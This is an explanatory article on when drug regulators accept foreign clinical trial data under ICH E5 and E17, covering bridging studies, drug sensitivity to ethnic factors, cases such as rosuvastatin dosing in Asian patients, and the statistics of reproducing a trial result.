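# Bridging studies and multiregional trials: when safety evidence from one country counts in another

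## What it means to accept foreign clinical evidence

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to persuade a drug regulator that the medicine works and that its harms are tolerable, and it has to do this more or less afresh in every country or bloc where it wants to sell. The evidence comes from clinical trials, which take years, cost a great deal and expose people to some risk. By the time a company applies in a second country, it has often finished the trials in the first. The second regulator then has results from thousands of patients, few or none of whom live in its country. It can accept those results or tell the company to run some or all of the trials again.

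The heart-failure drug dapagliflozin is a mild case of the problem. The trial behind it, DAPA-HF, had 4,744 patients: 2,154 in Europe, 1,096 in the Asia-Pacific region, 817 in South America and 677 in North America, according to *Latest trend of clinical trial requirements (Japan)* by Hana Sugai, a reviewer at the Japanese drug regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug for heart failure in May 2020, based on a trial in which six in seven patients were outside North America. The European Union and Japan approved it that November on the same data.

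The common rules for such decisions come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on technical guidelines. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), usually known as E5, covers applying results from one region to another, sometimes with a bridging study, which is a supplementary study in the new region. ICH's *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2017), or E17, covers trials like DAPA-HF that run in more than one region under a single protocol, or written plan.

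### What a trial measures

Drugs are usually tested in people in three phases. In phase I, a small group, often of healthy volunteers, takes the drug while investigators measure which doses they tolerate and how long the drug stays in the blood. In phase II, patients who have the disease take it at several doses so that the company can choose one for further testing. Phase III is meant to confirm the result, typically in hundreds or thousands of patients randomly assigned to the new drug or a control (a placebo or an existing treatment). Phase III takes most of the money and time, so companies mainly want to avoid repeating that phase.

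Efficacy is how well a drug treats a condition, and safety concerns the harm it causes. Both depend on the dose. Investigators measure efficacy by an endpoint, an outcome they fix in advance. In DAPA-HF, the endpoint was a composite of death from cardiovascular causes and hospital stays or urgent visits for heart failure. Some trials instead use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or cholesterol, which is quicker to measure and stands in for the illness the patient cares about.

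A dose-response curve shows how a drug's effect changes with the dose. A small change in dose makes little difference where the curve is flat but has a large effect where it is steep. This is one reason differences between populations matter, because people whose bodies clear a drug slowly are in effect taking a larger dose than the label shows.

Pharmacokinetics is what the body does to the drug: how it absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes it. Investigators study it mostly by taking blood samples over time. Pharmacodynamics is what the drug does to the body. Differences between populations are easier to find in pharmacokinetics than in pharmacodynamics. ICH regards pharmacokinetic differences as readily identified and attributes them mainly to intrinsic factors, which are traits of the people themselves, such as genes, weight and organ function. The response to a drug can also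 depend on extrinsic factors, such as medical practice, diet and how faithfully patients take their pills. The resulting differences may stay hidden until someone runs a clinical study in the new region, ICH's term for the place where the company is seeking approval. One documented difference in response is that ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, lower blood pressure less in Black patients.

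E5 calls the intrinsic and extrinsic factors together "ethnic factors". The name is slightly misleading, since ICH's list also includes climate, alcohol, schooling and how doctors define a disease.

### Three questions about a foreign trial

A regulator reviewing a foreign study has to answer three questions that are easily confused: whether the investigators conducted the study honestly and competently, whether it meets the regulator's own rules, and whether the result holds for the population the regulator serves. These are questions of conduct, requirements and extrapolation (applying results from one population to another).

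Conduct is largely a matter of good clinical practice, the agreed standard (ICH's guideline E6) for running, recording and inspecting trials. The Japanese Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Basic principles on Global Clinical Trials* (2007) requires every country and site in a global trial to be able to follow that standard and to accept an audit from Japan. Regulators know the hospitals in their own country but not those abroad. In *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, its 1985 explanation of its new rules, the FDA was concerned about foreign data because it was unfamiliar with many foreign investigators and could not inspect many of the studies on site. One critic objected that the FDA meant to weigh foreign investigators' reputations and publications, a test it did not apply to Americans. The agency replied that it reviews everybody's qualifications, that this is easier with people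 it already knows, and that it had also rejected data from unreliable American investigators.

Requirements are the regulator's rules about what counts as proof, including which endpoints, control group and definition of the disease are acceptable. An honest trial can still fail to meet them. E5 does not change each region's rules. ICH calls a set of data that satisfies all of them a complete clinical data package, wherever the data come from, and extrapolation becomes the issue only once the package is complete. ICH's *E5 Implementation Working Group Questions & Answers (R1)* (2006) considers a drug that behaves alike in all populations but was tested with endpoints or a control group that the new region does not accept. The new region does not have to take the data as evidence of efficacy, and if the company cannot persuade the regulator, E5 does not apply. The same is true of a trial in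 a condition that the new region does not regard as a pertinent disease.

Of the three questions, a bridging study answers only extrapolation, which is whether the results apply to the new region's population. The three need to be kept separate because their remedies differ. If the regulator doubts how the trial was conducted, it inspects the sites or checks the records some other way, and if it can't do either, it sets the data aside. If the package does not meet the rules, the company may need another trial, which can take place anywhere. Only a doubt about the population calls for data from the new region's own patients, or at least from people like them. Although bridging studies aren't designed to check conduct, a good result might give some indirect reassurance about it, since invented results are unlikely to be reproduced in a new study.

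Since 1985, a single paragraph of American law has set three kinds of conditions for approving a drug on foreign data alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign data* (2006), the FDA may do so if, first, the data meet the American criteria for approval and, second, they apply to the American population and American medical practice. The third kind concerns conduct. The investigators must be of recognised competence, and the FDA must be able to treat the data as valid without an inspection or validate them through one. The text that FindLaw carried in January 2025 opens with the same conditions.

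ICH counts the way a region designs and conducts its trials among the extrinsic ethnic factors, and expects that a regulator with little experience of accepting trials from a given region will usually want a controlled trial of its own. In its later questions and answers, ICH considers a case where a drug is insensitive to ethnic factors and medical practice is similar in both regions, but the regulator still wants another study. ICH answers that this is consistent with E5, because the need for bridging is always a matter of judgement, and familiarity with the other region is part of that judgement. This seems to be a real weakness in the scheme, because a regulator that does not yet trust another country's hospitals can ask for a study of its own patients, and the request would appear to be about biology.

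### From repeating trials to sharing them

According to Sugai, drug development in Japan in the early 1990s involved trials only in Japanese patients, and there was no guideline for using foreign data. In the United States, the FDA required some American data for nearly every new drug until 1985, although it increasingly relied on foreign studies in its decisions. The 1985 rule removed the presumption that American data were necessary and gave priority to the quality of the data, regardless of where they came from.

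Critics of that rule feared that weaker foreign studies would let worse drugs through. FDA officials answered that there was no public-health reason to refuse foreign data that applied to the American population, came from competent investigators and raised no doubts about validity. They also pointed out that the critics had not proposed any further safeguard. A federal commission wanted at least some American experience with each drug before approval, and would have accepted uncontrolled trials, in which doctors give the drug in something like ordinary practice. The agency thought this pointless, because an uncontrolled trial would add little to foreign data that met the three conditions and could not make up for the flaws in data that did not.

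Two commenters complained instead that the policy would encourage the "export of testing" and deprive the country of jobs and science. The agency saw some merit in this but refused to require domestic trials for trade reasons, especially when doing so might delay new drugs. It also expected most applications to still include some American data, partly because a drug sells better when American doctors already know it.

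ICH began in 1990 as the International Conference on Harmonisation and became a Council in October 2015, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. At first it brought together regulators and industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States. A draft of its E5 guideline went out for comment in 1997. FDA's *Draft Guideline on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1997) already contained the central premise of the final version, which ICH adopted on 5 February 1998, that the entire clinical programme need not be repeated in the new region. ICH reasoned that many medicines have comparable effects across regions, and that repeating the trials for every compound delays treatment and wastes money. Where doubt remained, a limited amount of new data, in most cases from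 a single study, should settle it.

ICH also hoped that the need for bridging would lessen as regulators gained experience. It repeated this hope in November 2003, in ten questions and answers on how to apply E5. In June 2006 it added an eleventh to correct companies' impression that a bridging study must wait until development elsewhere is complete. ICH explained that the study can take place at the beginning, middle or end of development, and that a multiregional trial can serve as the bridging study if it enrols enough patients from the region in question and gives persuasive results there.

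Running bridging studies one step behind Western trials had shortened drug development in Japan but had not ended the country's "drug lag", the years by which new medicines arrived later there than elsewhere. In September 2007 the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare issued its principles on global trials and urged companies to include Japan early, by the dose-finding study at the latest. According to Sugai, one of Japan's 81 new drug approvals in the 2007 fiscal year was based on a multiregional trial, compared with 62 of 123 in 2020.

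ICH adopted E17, its guideline on multiregional trials, on 16 November 2017. Its design rules assume that the treatment effect applies to the whole target population, and a company spreads its patients over the regions so that regulators can see how far that assumption holds. ICH expected such trials to become generally the preferred option for drugs that a company plans to submit in several regions. E5 remains in use for regions that a trial leaves out and for drugs whose development is already complete abroad.

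### Data and verdict

E5 and E17 are about accepting data, and they don't oblige one regulator to agree with another's decision. *Covid-19 vaccines* (2021), a chapter of the World Health Organization's safety manual, describes a scale for how far an authority accepts another's decisions. At one end, each authority decides entirely for itself. Reliance is further along the scale, and means that an authority gives significant weight to another's assessment but stays responsible for its own decision. Recognition is at the far end, and is a formal arrangement with a basis in law under which an authority adopts another's decision with no further assessment.

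In the dapagliflozin case, three authorities accepted the same data and each made its own decision, two of them six months after the first. All three agreed, but they could have reached different decisions without disputing the facts because, as ICH notes, the same disease can occur at different rates in different places. Suppose a drug cuts heart attacks by a quarter everywhere. Treating 1,000 people would prevent 20 heart attacks in a country where 8 in 100 untreated patients would have one, but only 5 in a country where 2 in 100 would. If the drug also causes serious bleeding in 10 of every 1,000 patients, the first country may well approve it and the second refuse, even though the trial was sound and its result applied in both.

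Another regulator's work is also more useful for some of the three questions than for others. If it has inspected the hospitals, its findings on conduct are useful to every country, and its view on requirements may also apply in countries with similar rules. It has had much less reason to ask whether the result holds for another country's population.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, used as evidence about its safety. A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful output or use, such as training the system to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. When testers in one state have evaluated a system and its safeguards, a second state must decide whether to rely on their work or test again. The second state too needs to know whether the testers did the job properly, whether the test meets national requirements and whether the result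 holds for its languages and users.

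## How ICH E5 judges a foreign data package

Appendix B of E5 sets out the decision for medicines in a one-page flow chart with two main questions, one about requirements and one about extrapolation. Good clinical practice is one of the requirements, so a regulator's doubts about the investigators fall under the same question as its doubts about endpoints and control groups.

The answers combine into four outcomes:

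| | The foreign results apply to the new population | The foreign results may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| The package meets the requirements | No further clinical study | A bridging study |
| The package does not meet them | Additional studies to meet the requirements | Studies to meet the requirements and to bridge |

If a foreign data package leaves a regulatory requirement unmet and also needs a bridging study, one new trial may be enough. ICH notes that a company can design the trial that meets the requirement to serve as the bridging study too. The regulator then judges whether the package is acceptable with the new results added.

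### The region's own requirements

A complete package has to describe, for the people who took the drug abroad, its pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics, how its effect changes with the dose, how well it works and what harm it does. The trials must be "adequate and well-controlled", which ICH takes to mean that the design allows a valid comparison with a control group, the investigators guarded against bias when they assigned patients to treatments and measured the results, and the analysis suits the design.

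Most regulators would ask for that much anyway. Disagreements are more likely over the choice of control, the endpoint and the definition of the disease, all of which must be acceptable in the new region. For example, a trial might show that a new blood-pressure drug works better than 5 mg of an older one. If doctors in the new region prescribe the older drug at 10 mg, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug is better than what their patients already take. The additional studies that ICH expects regulators to request include trials against a different comparator at the dose approved in the new region, studies in patients with poor kidney or liver function, and studies of interactions with other drugs.

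The package must include pharmacokinetic data, and if possible pharmacodynamic data, from people relevant to the new region. The company can collect these data abroad, in what ICH calls a population representative of the new region, meaning one that includes the region's major racial groups. A company applying in Japan could, for instance, measure blood levels of the drug in volunteers of Japanese descent in California. Such a study would pick up the effects of genes and body size but could easily miss those of Japanese diet or medical practice.

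A company can still argue for an endpoint or a control group that the new region does not usually accept. In its questions and answers, ICH advises a company that has approvals in two regions and is about to apply in a third to review the third region's requirements. If the control, the endpoint or another key design feature is not known to be acceptable there, the company should explain how and why that feature should count. ICH also recommends talking to the regulators while the trials are still being planned.

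If the argument fails, the regulator may require a study in the new region, using criteria that both sides agree on. This goes further than the guideline itself, which allows a study that completes the package to take place anywhere. A regulator that objects to an endpoint can therefore get a trial in its own patients without arguing that they differ from patients elsewhere.

Disagreement over which diseases are pertinent can arise when doctors in one country prescribe drugs for a mild condition that doctors elsewhere leave alone.

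The two questions overlap more than the chart shows. E5 lists disease definitions, treatment habits and endpoints again in Appendix A, as extrinsic ethnic factors that may affect extrapolation. A regulator could therefore consider an unfamiliar way of diagnosing depression under either question. If it treats the diagnosis as a failure to meet its requirements, E5 does not apply and it can ask for whatever its rules demand. If it treats the diagnosis as an extrinsic factor, ICH expects it to request only the data it needs to judge extrapolation, usually a single trial. ICH gives no rule for deciding which question applies in such cases, so the regulator has considerable discretion over how much data to request.

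### The same drug at a different event rate

A drug may provide less benefit in a region where the event it prevents, such as a stroke, is rarer, even if the foreign data package is complete and its result applies there. ICH says that most regulators would probably not want a definitive trial repeated locally in this case, though there can be exceptions.

If a share *p* of untreated patients would have the event, and the drug lowers that risk by a fraction *r*, then treating 1,000 patients prevents 1,000 × *p* × *r* events. With a 25% reduction, that is 25 events where 10% of untreated patients would have one, and 5 events where 2% would. If the drug also causes serious bleeding in 10 of every 1,000 patients in both places, it prevents 2.5 events for each bleed it causes at the higher event rate, but causes two bleeds for each event it prevents at the lower rate.

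The treatment prevents as many strokes as it causes bleeds when *p* equals the bleeding rate divided by *r*, here 1% ÷ 25%, or 4%. The regulator also has to decide how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. If it considers a bleed half as bad, the break-even rate drops to 2%, which is the rate in the low-risk country.

ICH adds that a region might in some cases need its own clinical trial to assess the drug's value. Such a trial would be expensive because it would need many patients, especially where events are rare. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true 25% reduction in events needs about 2,000 patients in each group when the event rate is 10%, and nearly 11,000 when it is 2%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The foreign trial has already measured the reduction, but the new region still needs its own event rate, which it could often take from hospital records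 or disease registries. A new trial makes more sense if the regulator suspects that the percentage reduction is smaller in low-risk patients, or that the side effect is more common among its own patients.

### What makes a drug sensitive

Whether foreign data can be extrapolated depends on facts about the populations and the drug. Appendix A lists the intrinsic and extrinsic factors that describe a population. Intrinsic factors include genes, age, weight, organ function and the sensitivity of the receptors on which a drug acts. Extrinsic factors include sunlight, pollution, language, income and smoking. ICH considers it critical to compare a drug's behaviour in what it calls the three major racial groups most relevant to its founding regions: Asian, Black and Caucasian.

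Populations often differ in many of these respects without it affecting treatment. In *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia*, a review of the evidence on ethnic differences, Skerritt, Chan and Chakravarty (2026) note that average body mass can differ by 20–30% between countries and that even this may not justify different doses of an oral drug. Whether a difference matters depends on the drug's properties, which Appendix D covers. ICH calls a drug ethnically sensitive if its properties suggest that ethnic factors could have a clinically significant effect on its safety, efficacy or dose-response, and insensitive if they suggest little potential for this.

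Many of the properties in Appendix D concern how much of the drug stays in the blood. A patient's exposure, meaning the blood level added up over time, equals the amount of drug that reaches the blood divided by the rate at which the body clears it. If one liver enzyme does 90% of the clearing and a patient has a gene variant that halves the enzyme's speed, clearance falls to 55% of normal (the other 10% plus half of 90%), so exposure rises about 1.8-fold. If the same enzyme does only 30% of the clearing, clearance falls to 85% and exposure rises by less than a fifth. A drug that the body breaks down through one main pathway is therefore more worrying than one with several, and a drug that the body hardly breaks down at all is less worrying still.

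Such a variant can cause a difference between populations only if it is also more common in one than in another. Skerritt and colleagues give the example of a variant of the gene for CYP2D6, a liver enzyme that acts on the breast-cancer drug tamoxifen, among others. The variant has a frequency of 42% in Asian populations and 3–7% in others. The effect can also be reversed if the drug is a prodrug, which becomes active only after the body converts it. People with a slow version of the converting enzyme then get too little of the active drug.

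Absorption works similarly. Bioavailability is the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream. If a fatty meal raises it from 10% to 20%, the patient's exposure doubles, but exposure to a drug with 90% bioavailability can rise by at most a ninth. ICH also counts non-linear pharmacokinetics as a warning sign, because doubling the dose of such a drug may much more than double the blood level, and a small difference between people can grow into a large one.

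How much a higher blood level matters depends on the dose-response curve, and ICH lists a steep curve as a warning sign. It also lists a narrow therapeutic dose range, meaning a small gap between the lowest dose that works and the highest dose that brings further benefit.

A few items on the list concern how people use the drug. One is a high likelihood that patients will take it with many other medicines, since those vary between countries. Another is a high likelihood of inappropriate use, and ICH gives painkillers and tranquillisers as examples. These factors have little to do with biology, and a laboratory study would not reveal them.

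ICH warns that no one property predicts how sensitive a drug is, and it gives no weights or scores. It says a regulator may be able to do without a bridging study in two cases. The first is an insensitive drug where medical practice and the conduct of trials are broadly similar in the two regions. The second is a sensitive drug where the two populations are ethnically similar and doctors have enough experience with related drugs to know that the class works in much the same way in both places. In other cases the regulator will often want new data, ranging from a small study of the drug's action on the body to a full controlled trial.

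For a company that hopes to avoid this, ICH advises first identifying the intrinsic factors that differ between the two regions and showing that they don't substantially change the drug's effect. It also advises then identifying the extrinsic factors that are similar and explaining why any significant differences would not alter the conclusions. Data on related drugs can help a lot. If five other drugs of the same class already work at the same doses in both regions, the sixth probably will too.

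### Two cholesterol drugs

Rosuvastatin, which AstraZeneca sells as Crestor, is a statin, one of the most common kinds of cholesterol-lowering pill. The FDA approved it in August 2003. In March 2005 the FDA (2005) announced a revised label that included the results of a later pharmacokinetic study in Asian-Americans. According to the label, *Crestor PI*, median exposure and peak blood level were both about twice as high in Asian subjects as in a Caucasian control group. An earlier analysis had found no clinically relevant differences among Caucasian, Hispanic and Black or Afro-Caribbean groups.

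The FDA was concerned about muscle damage, a rare but serious side effect of all statins, and drew particular attention to Crestor's highest dose, 40 mg. It told doctors to start Asian patients on the lowest dose, 5 mg a day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Advisory Targets Asian Patients* (2005), the company's study indicated that half the standard dose could lower cholesterol just as much in these patients. The FDA still recommends the 5 mg starting dose in Crestor's current label, and advises doctors to weigh the risks and benefits if doses up to 20 mg don't control an Asian patient's cholesterol.

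The remedy was a lower dose, as E5 would lead one to expect. ICH notes that a purely pharmacokinetic difference does not always call for a new trial, because a regulator can sometimes correct for it by adjusting the dose. The case is odd because the problem arose within one country. The FDA approved the drug for the whole American population and learned over a year later that the usual doses gave one part of that population twice the exposure. A domestic trial can miss such a difference, just as a foreign one can, if it includes too few people from the affected group.

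Appendix D probably would not have given much warning either. *Effect of Genetic Variants on Rosuvastatin Pharmacokinetics in Healthy Volunteers* explains that prescribing guidance for rosuvastatin is now based on two genes, ABCG2 and SLCO1B1. Both encode transporters, proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. Appendix D mentions enzymes with common genetic variants but not transporters. The genes also may not explain the whole difference in exposure between Asian and Caucasian subjects. A meta-analysis, *The Association between ABCG2 421C>A (rs2231142) Polymorphism and Rosuvastatin Pharmacokinetics*, found that carriers of one ABCG2 variant had 50% higher exposure than people without it. Even if every Asian subject had carried that variant and no Caucasian subject had, the variant would explain only half of a twofold difference.

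Evolocumab also lowers cholesterol, but it is a monoclonal antibody, a large protein made to bind to one target. Skerritt and colleagues cite an analysis that found no difference between Caucasian and Asian populations in its pharmacokinetics or pharmacodynamics. They give two reasons why antibodies in general are insensitive to ethnic factors. First, the liver enzymes that break down small molecules (the chemical compounds in most pills) don't break down antibodies, so variants in the genes for those enzymes don't matter. Second, antibodies commonly have flat dose-response curves, so moderate differences in blood level are unimportant. Skerritt and colleagues attribute the differences that some studies found between Japanese and Caucasian people to body weight or to the amount of the antibody's target in the body.

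A doctor can measure both of these in a single patient, and Skerritt and colleagues think the same approach would often be better for small molecules too. They point out that you can't tell much about an individual from average frequencies. One variant of the gene for the enzyme CYP2C9 occurs in up to 11% of Caucasians and 5% of East Asians, so the great majority of both groups don't have it. For rosuvastatin, a genetic test would identify which Asian patients need a low dose, along with some patients of other backgrounds who need one. But tests cost money, and many clinics aren't set up to use them. As long as doctors prescribe without testing, the average matters because a regulator has to choose a starting dose for a population.

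### How common the differences are

Skerritt and colleagues, whose affiliations include the drug company Eli Lilly, argue that important ethnic differences are uncommon and becoming rarer. Part of their evidence is that 21% of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013 showed differences linked to race, ethnicity or genetics, compared with 10% between 2014 and 2019.

The earlier figure comes from *Racial/ethnic differences in drug disposition and response* (Ramamoorthy, Pacanowski and colleagues, 2015), a review of six years of approvals. The review found that about a fifth of the drugs showed a difference in exposure or response between racial or ethnic groups, but this led to different prescribing advice for a particular population in only a few cases. The later figure comes from *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Drug Disposition and Response* (Ramamoorthy, Kim and colleagues,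 2022), which also counts drugs affected by genes that vary in frequency across the world.

*Clinical Pharmacology Considerations for Evaluating Race, Ethnicity, Geography, and Ancestry* (Ramamoorthy, 2023), a set of slides covering all 428 drugs from both periods, defines a pharmacokinetic difference as a change of more than 20% in exposure, peak level or a similar measure. That threshold is low. Skerritt and colleagues consider that even a 20–40% difference in blood levels would rarely require a different dose, except for drugs with a narrow margin between the effective and the harmful dose. So the 21% and 10% figures probably overstate how often a regulator needs to act.

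They could also be too low because investigators can't find a difference in a group they hardly enrolled. Ramamoorthy, Kim and colleagues warn that the assessment of risks and benefits can remain incomplete for such groups. This makes the fall from 21% to 10% hard to interpret from the percentages alone. Skerritt and colleagues attribute it to the growing share of antibodies and other biological drugs among new approvals, but a decline in how well trials represented the groups concerned could also explain it.

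Skerritt and colleagues cite a newer count based on the labels of 620 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2023. Ethnic differences in pharmacokinetics appear in 6.5% of the labels (about 40 drugs), differences in safety in 1.6% (about 10) and differences in efficacy in 0.6% (about 4). The pharmacokinetic figure is lower than Ramamoorthy's totals, probably because those also include genetic differences. The drop from 40 drugs to 4 suggests that most differences in blood level make no visible difference to whether the drug works. However, the labels could miss some differences in efficacy, because these take many more patients to detect than differences in blood level.

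Evidence from Japan is similar. *Surveys/Research Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in Global Drug Development* covers 74 drugs that a group of companies launched there between 2009 and 2019. For 69 of them, both the company and the Japanese regulator saw little or no clinically relevant ethnic sensitivity, although these include some drugs with too little data to judge. In the other five, exposure was 1.4 to 1.9 times higher in Japanese or Asian subjects, and four of the five had a different clinical dose for Japanese patients. Body weight and known differences in enzymes or transporters could fully explain the gap for only one of the five. As with rosuvastatin, the difference was easier to measure than to predict from the drug's properties.

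*Exploration of pharmacokinetic differences between East Asians and Caucasians* (2024) provides some support for ICH's concern about metabolism. Four of the nine studies it covers showed exposure 1.3 to 1.8 times higher in East Asians. All four drugs were cleared mainly by the liver, with less than 5% excreted unchanged in the urine. Nine studies is a small number, and the investigators could not identify the pathway for one of the four drugs.

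### Different doses in similar populations

Approved doses vary more than one would expect from these figures. Skerritt and colleagues report that over 40% of small-molecule drugs had different dosing regimens in South Korea and Japan, compared with just over 10% of monoclonal antibodies. This seems at first to strongly support Appendix D.

*The necessary conduct* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared the total daily doses of 287 drugs that were on the Japanese regulator's list of approvals from April 2012 to March 2020 and that Korea had also approved. The doses differed for 104 of the drugs (36%), and about nine in ten of those were small molecules.

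Skerritt and colleagues describe all 287 as drugs approved between 2012 and 2020, but only 147 were new approvals. The other 140 were listed because Japan had changed part of an existing approval. Doses differed for 41 of the new approvals (28%) and 63 of the changed ones (45%). Older products therefore account for much of the overall figure, and the two countries agree more often on doses for new drugs.

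Large biological differences between Koreans and Japanese are also unlikely. Jeon and colleagues cite frequencies of 30.5% in Koreans, 27.7% in Chinese and 23.3% in Japanese people for a common variant of the gene for the enzyme CYP2C19. They suspect that differences in legislation account for some of the differences in dose, and give the example of voriconazole, an antifungal drug whose doses differ within the region although its pharmacokinetics and the relevant genes are relatively similar across the countries. They also compared the disputed doses with those in China and Taiwan, where they could find the information. If anything, Japan's doses were the unusual ones. They matched China's for 10 drugs and Taiwan's for 4, while Korea's matched China's for 19 and Taiwan's for 18.

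Other studies that Skerritt and colleagues cite point to the Japanese regulator's habits. One, on 62 drugs, mostly for blood pressure and cholesterol, concluded that Japanese reviewers put more emphasis on avoiding side effects and American reviewers more on efficacy. Another compared the doses of drugs approved in both countries between 2003 and 2008. Cancer and antiviral drugs had similar doses, but many drugs for the nervous and hormonal systems had lower doses in Japan. The study attributed the lower doses to more careful dose-finding there.

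The same two regulators approved both antibodies and small molecules, so habit alone does not explain why antibody doses differ so much less. Flat dose-response curves may be part of the reason, because a cautious reviewer gains little by lowering the dose of a drug whose side effects hardly depend on it. Antibodies are also newer on average, and new drugs of all kinds show fewer dose differences. Small molecules can also have the same dose across regions. *Impact of race on dose selection of molecular-targeted agents* covers 17 targeted cancer drugs, including small molecules such as gefitinib and lapatinib, that Japan and either the United States or the European Union approved between 2001 and 2015. All 17 have identical doses in North America, Europe and Asia, although the companies had run separate early trials in Asian patients for 16 of them. In three cases, those trials led to a different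 recommended dose from the Western trials, for reasons unrelated to race.

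## What a bridging study tests and how its result is read

A bridging study can be as small as a set of blood tests or as large as a repeat of the foreign trial. Under ICH's scheme, the company submits it with any foreign data from people like those in the new region.

### Choosing the study

| Situation | Study in the new region |
|---|---|
| The drug is insensitive to ethnic factors and medical practice is similar, or the drug is sensitive but the populations are similar and doctors know its class | None |
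| The regulator needs no further efficacy data but wants blood levels from its own population | Pharmacokinetic study |
| The drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but medical practice is similar and doctors know the class | Controlled study with a pharmacological endpoint |
| The dose is in doubt, medical practice differs, the class is unfamiliar, or the regulator has little experience of trials from the foreign region | Controlled clinical trial |

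Regulators can give a lot of weight to blood levels when deciding whether foreign evidence applies. *Clinical data required for the approval of pediatric pharmaceuticals in Japan* (Haigo, Matsuda and Shikano, 2025) reviews the Japanese regulator's reports on 171 products with uses in children, approved between April 2019 and February 2024. The reports discussed extrapolation from children abroad for 93 of the products, and for 68 of those they discussed similarity in pharmacokinetics. Only 10 of the 171 had confirmatory trials exclusively in Japanese children, and 25 had paediatric trials only from outside Japan.

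A pharmacological endpoint is an effect on the body that reflects what the drug is supposed to do. For a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, investigators might measure how much the drug lowers the pulse during exercise. That takes days, whereas counting heart attacks takes years. ICH suggests measuring blood levels at the same time to help explain any difference in response. If patients in the new region have the same blood levels as patients abroad but respond less, the cause isn't how their bodies absorb or clear the drug. In that case, the company generally has to run a controlled trial with clinical endpoints.

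The controlled trial is often a randomised, fixed-dose, dose-response study. Investigators randomly assign each patient to placebo or one of several doses, say 5, 10 or 20 mg, and keep the patient on that assignment. If doctors could raise the dose until each patient improved, the patients who respond worst would end up on the highest doses, and the dose-response curve would be hard to interpret. With fixed doses, the regulator can compare the local curve with the foreign one.

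ICH allows a company to run a shorter trial with a standard clinical endpoint, or one with a validated surrogate endpoint, instead of copying the foreign study. A company that counted strokes over five years abroad might therefore need only a few months of blood-pressure readings in the new region.

### Why one trial can be enough

The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials of a new drug. *Reproducibility probability in clinical trials* (Shao and Chow, 2002) explains that the second trial tests whether the first result is reproducible. A company with a single trial in the new region seems to fall short of the two-trial standard.

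According to ICH, if the local study supports the same conclusions as the foreign trials, the regulator would probably treat the foreign data as confirmation and should need no further trial. The best dose and the size of the effect need not be identical in the two regions. This holds even for a drug that is sensitive to ethnic factors and used in different medical settings, provided that the regulator considers the foreign studies relevant and they meet its other requirements.

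This confirmation is weaker than it looks when a drug works abroad but not in the new region, which is the case bridging is meant to catch. At the usual two-sided 5% level, a drug that works nowhere has a 1 in 40 chance of a significant result in its favour in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of such a result in both of two independent trials. But if the drug works abroad, the foreign trials will probably succeed, so the chance of a false positive in the new region depends on the local trial alone and is 1 in 40 again.

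A successful bridging study can also make other foreign results usable in the new region. If the company has studied elderly patients or patients with kidney disease abroad, and those studies meet the new region's requirements, ICH thinks it will probably not have to address those groups again. A new use in a special group, such as depression in children, might still need its own bridging study. If a drug has several approved uses, an extension of the bridged use may need no further study, but a quite different use may need another bridging study, and the regulator decides case by case.

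Pfizer's Viagra was the first drug approved in Japan through bridging, and the total later passed 50. In 2017, *Utilization of the Bridging Strategy for the Development of New Drugs*, by Kogure, Koyama and Hidaka, still listed bridging and global trials as the two main ways of developing cancer drugs for Japan. The number of approvals can't give a success rate because it leaves out drugs whose bridging studies failed.

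### Four possible outcomes

In the simplest case, the dose-response curve, benefits and harms all look similar to those abroad, and the regulator can apply the foreign data without adjustment.

Sometimes the results are similar but at a different dose. If 10 mg in the new region has the same effect as 20 mg abroad, and both doses produce the same blood level, the foreign data still apply because patients in both places get the same exposure. As with rosuvastatin, changing the dose can be enough, though ICH expects the company to justify the change, for instance with pharmacokinetic data. That justification may not always be available. Applied Clinical Trials (2003) reported that most differences between Japanese and Western doses seemed to come from medical practice or culture. If the new region's dose is higher for reasons other than pharmacokinetics, ICH warns that the company may have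 to supply more safety data, since its foreign patients may never have had that much of the drug in their blood.

A study can also bridge efficacy but include too few patients to show whether the side effects are the same. The company may then need to collect more safety data, possibly in a separate study.

Finally, the study may fail to show that the drug is safe and effective in the new region. The company then needs more clinical data, such as full confirmatory trials, and has lost most of the time that bridging was meant to save.

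It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. *Use of Prior Information for Bayesian Evaluation of Bridging Studies* (2007), by Hsiao, Hsu and colleagues, presents three invented cases based on their experience of reviewing such studies. In each case, a drug has lowered diastolic blood pressure by about 14 mmHg more than placebo in three foreign trials with 918 patients.

| Hypothetical bridging study | Advantage over placebo | Two-sided p-value |
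|---|---|---|
| 129 patients | 13 mmHg | below 0.0001 |
| 129 patients | 0.9 mmHg | 0.64 |
| 47 patients | 7 mmHg | 0.07 |

The study with an advantage of 13 mmHg clearly succeeded, and the one with 0.9 mmHg clearly failed. The 47-patient study is inconclusive because its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to just over 14 mmHg, so the drug might do nothing in the new region or might work as well as it does abroad. *Assessing sensitivity and similarity in bridging studies* (2002) points out that ICH gives no criterion for similarity, and statisticians have proposed many.

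### The chance of a repeat

Shao and Chow's reproducibility probability is the chance that a second trial will be significant, given the result of the first. It is calculated from the first trial's z-value, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The simplest version, which Shao and Chow call the estimated power approach, assumes that the first trial measured the effect exactly. If the first trial's result is z, the result of a second trial of the same size will vary around z with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the second result exceeds 1.96 is then Φ(z − 1.96), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the foreign trial gave z = 2.5, a second trial has about a 71% chance of also being significant, and if it gave z = 3.5, the chance is about 94%.

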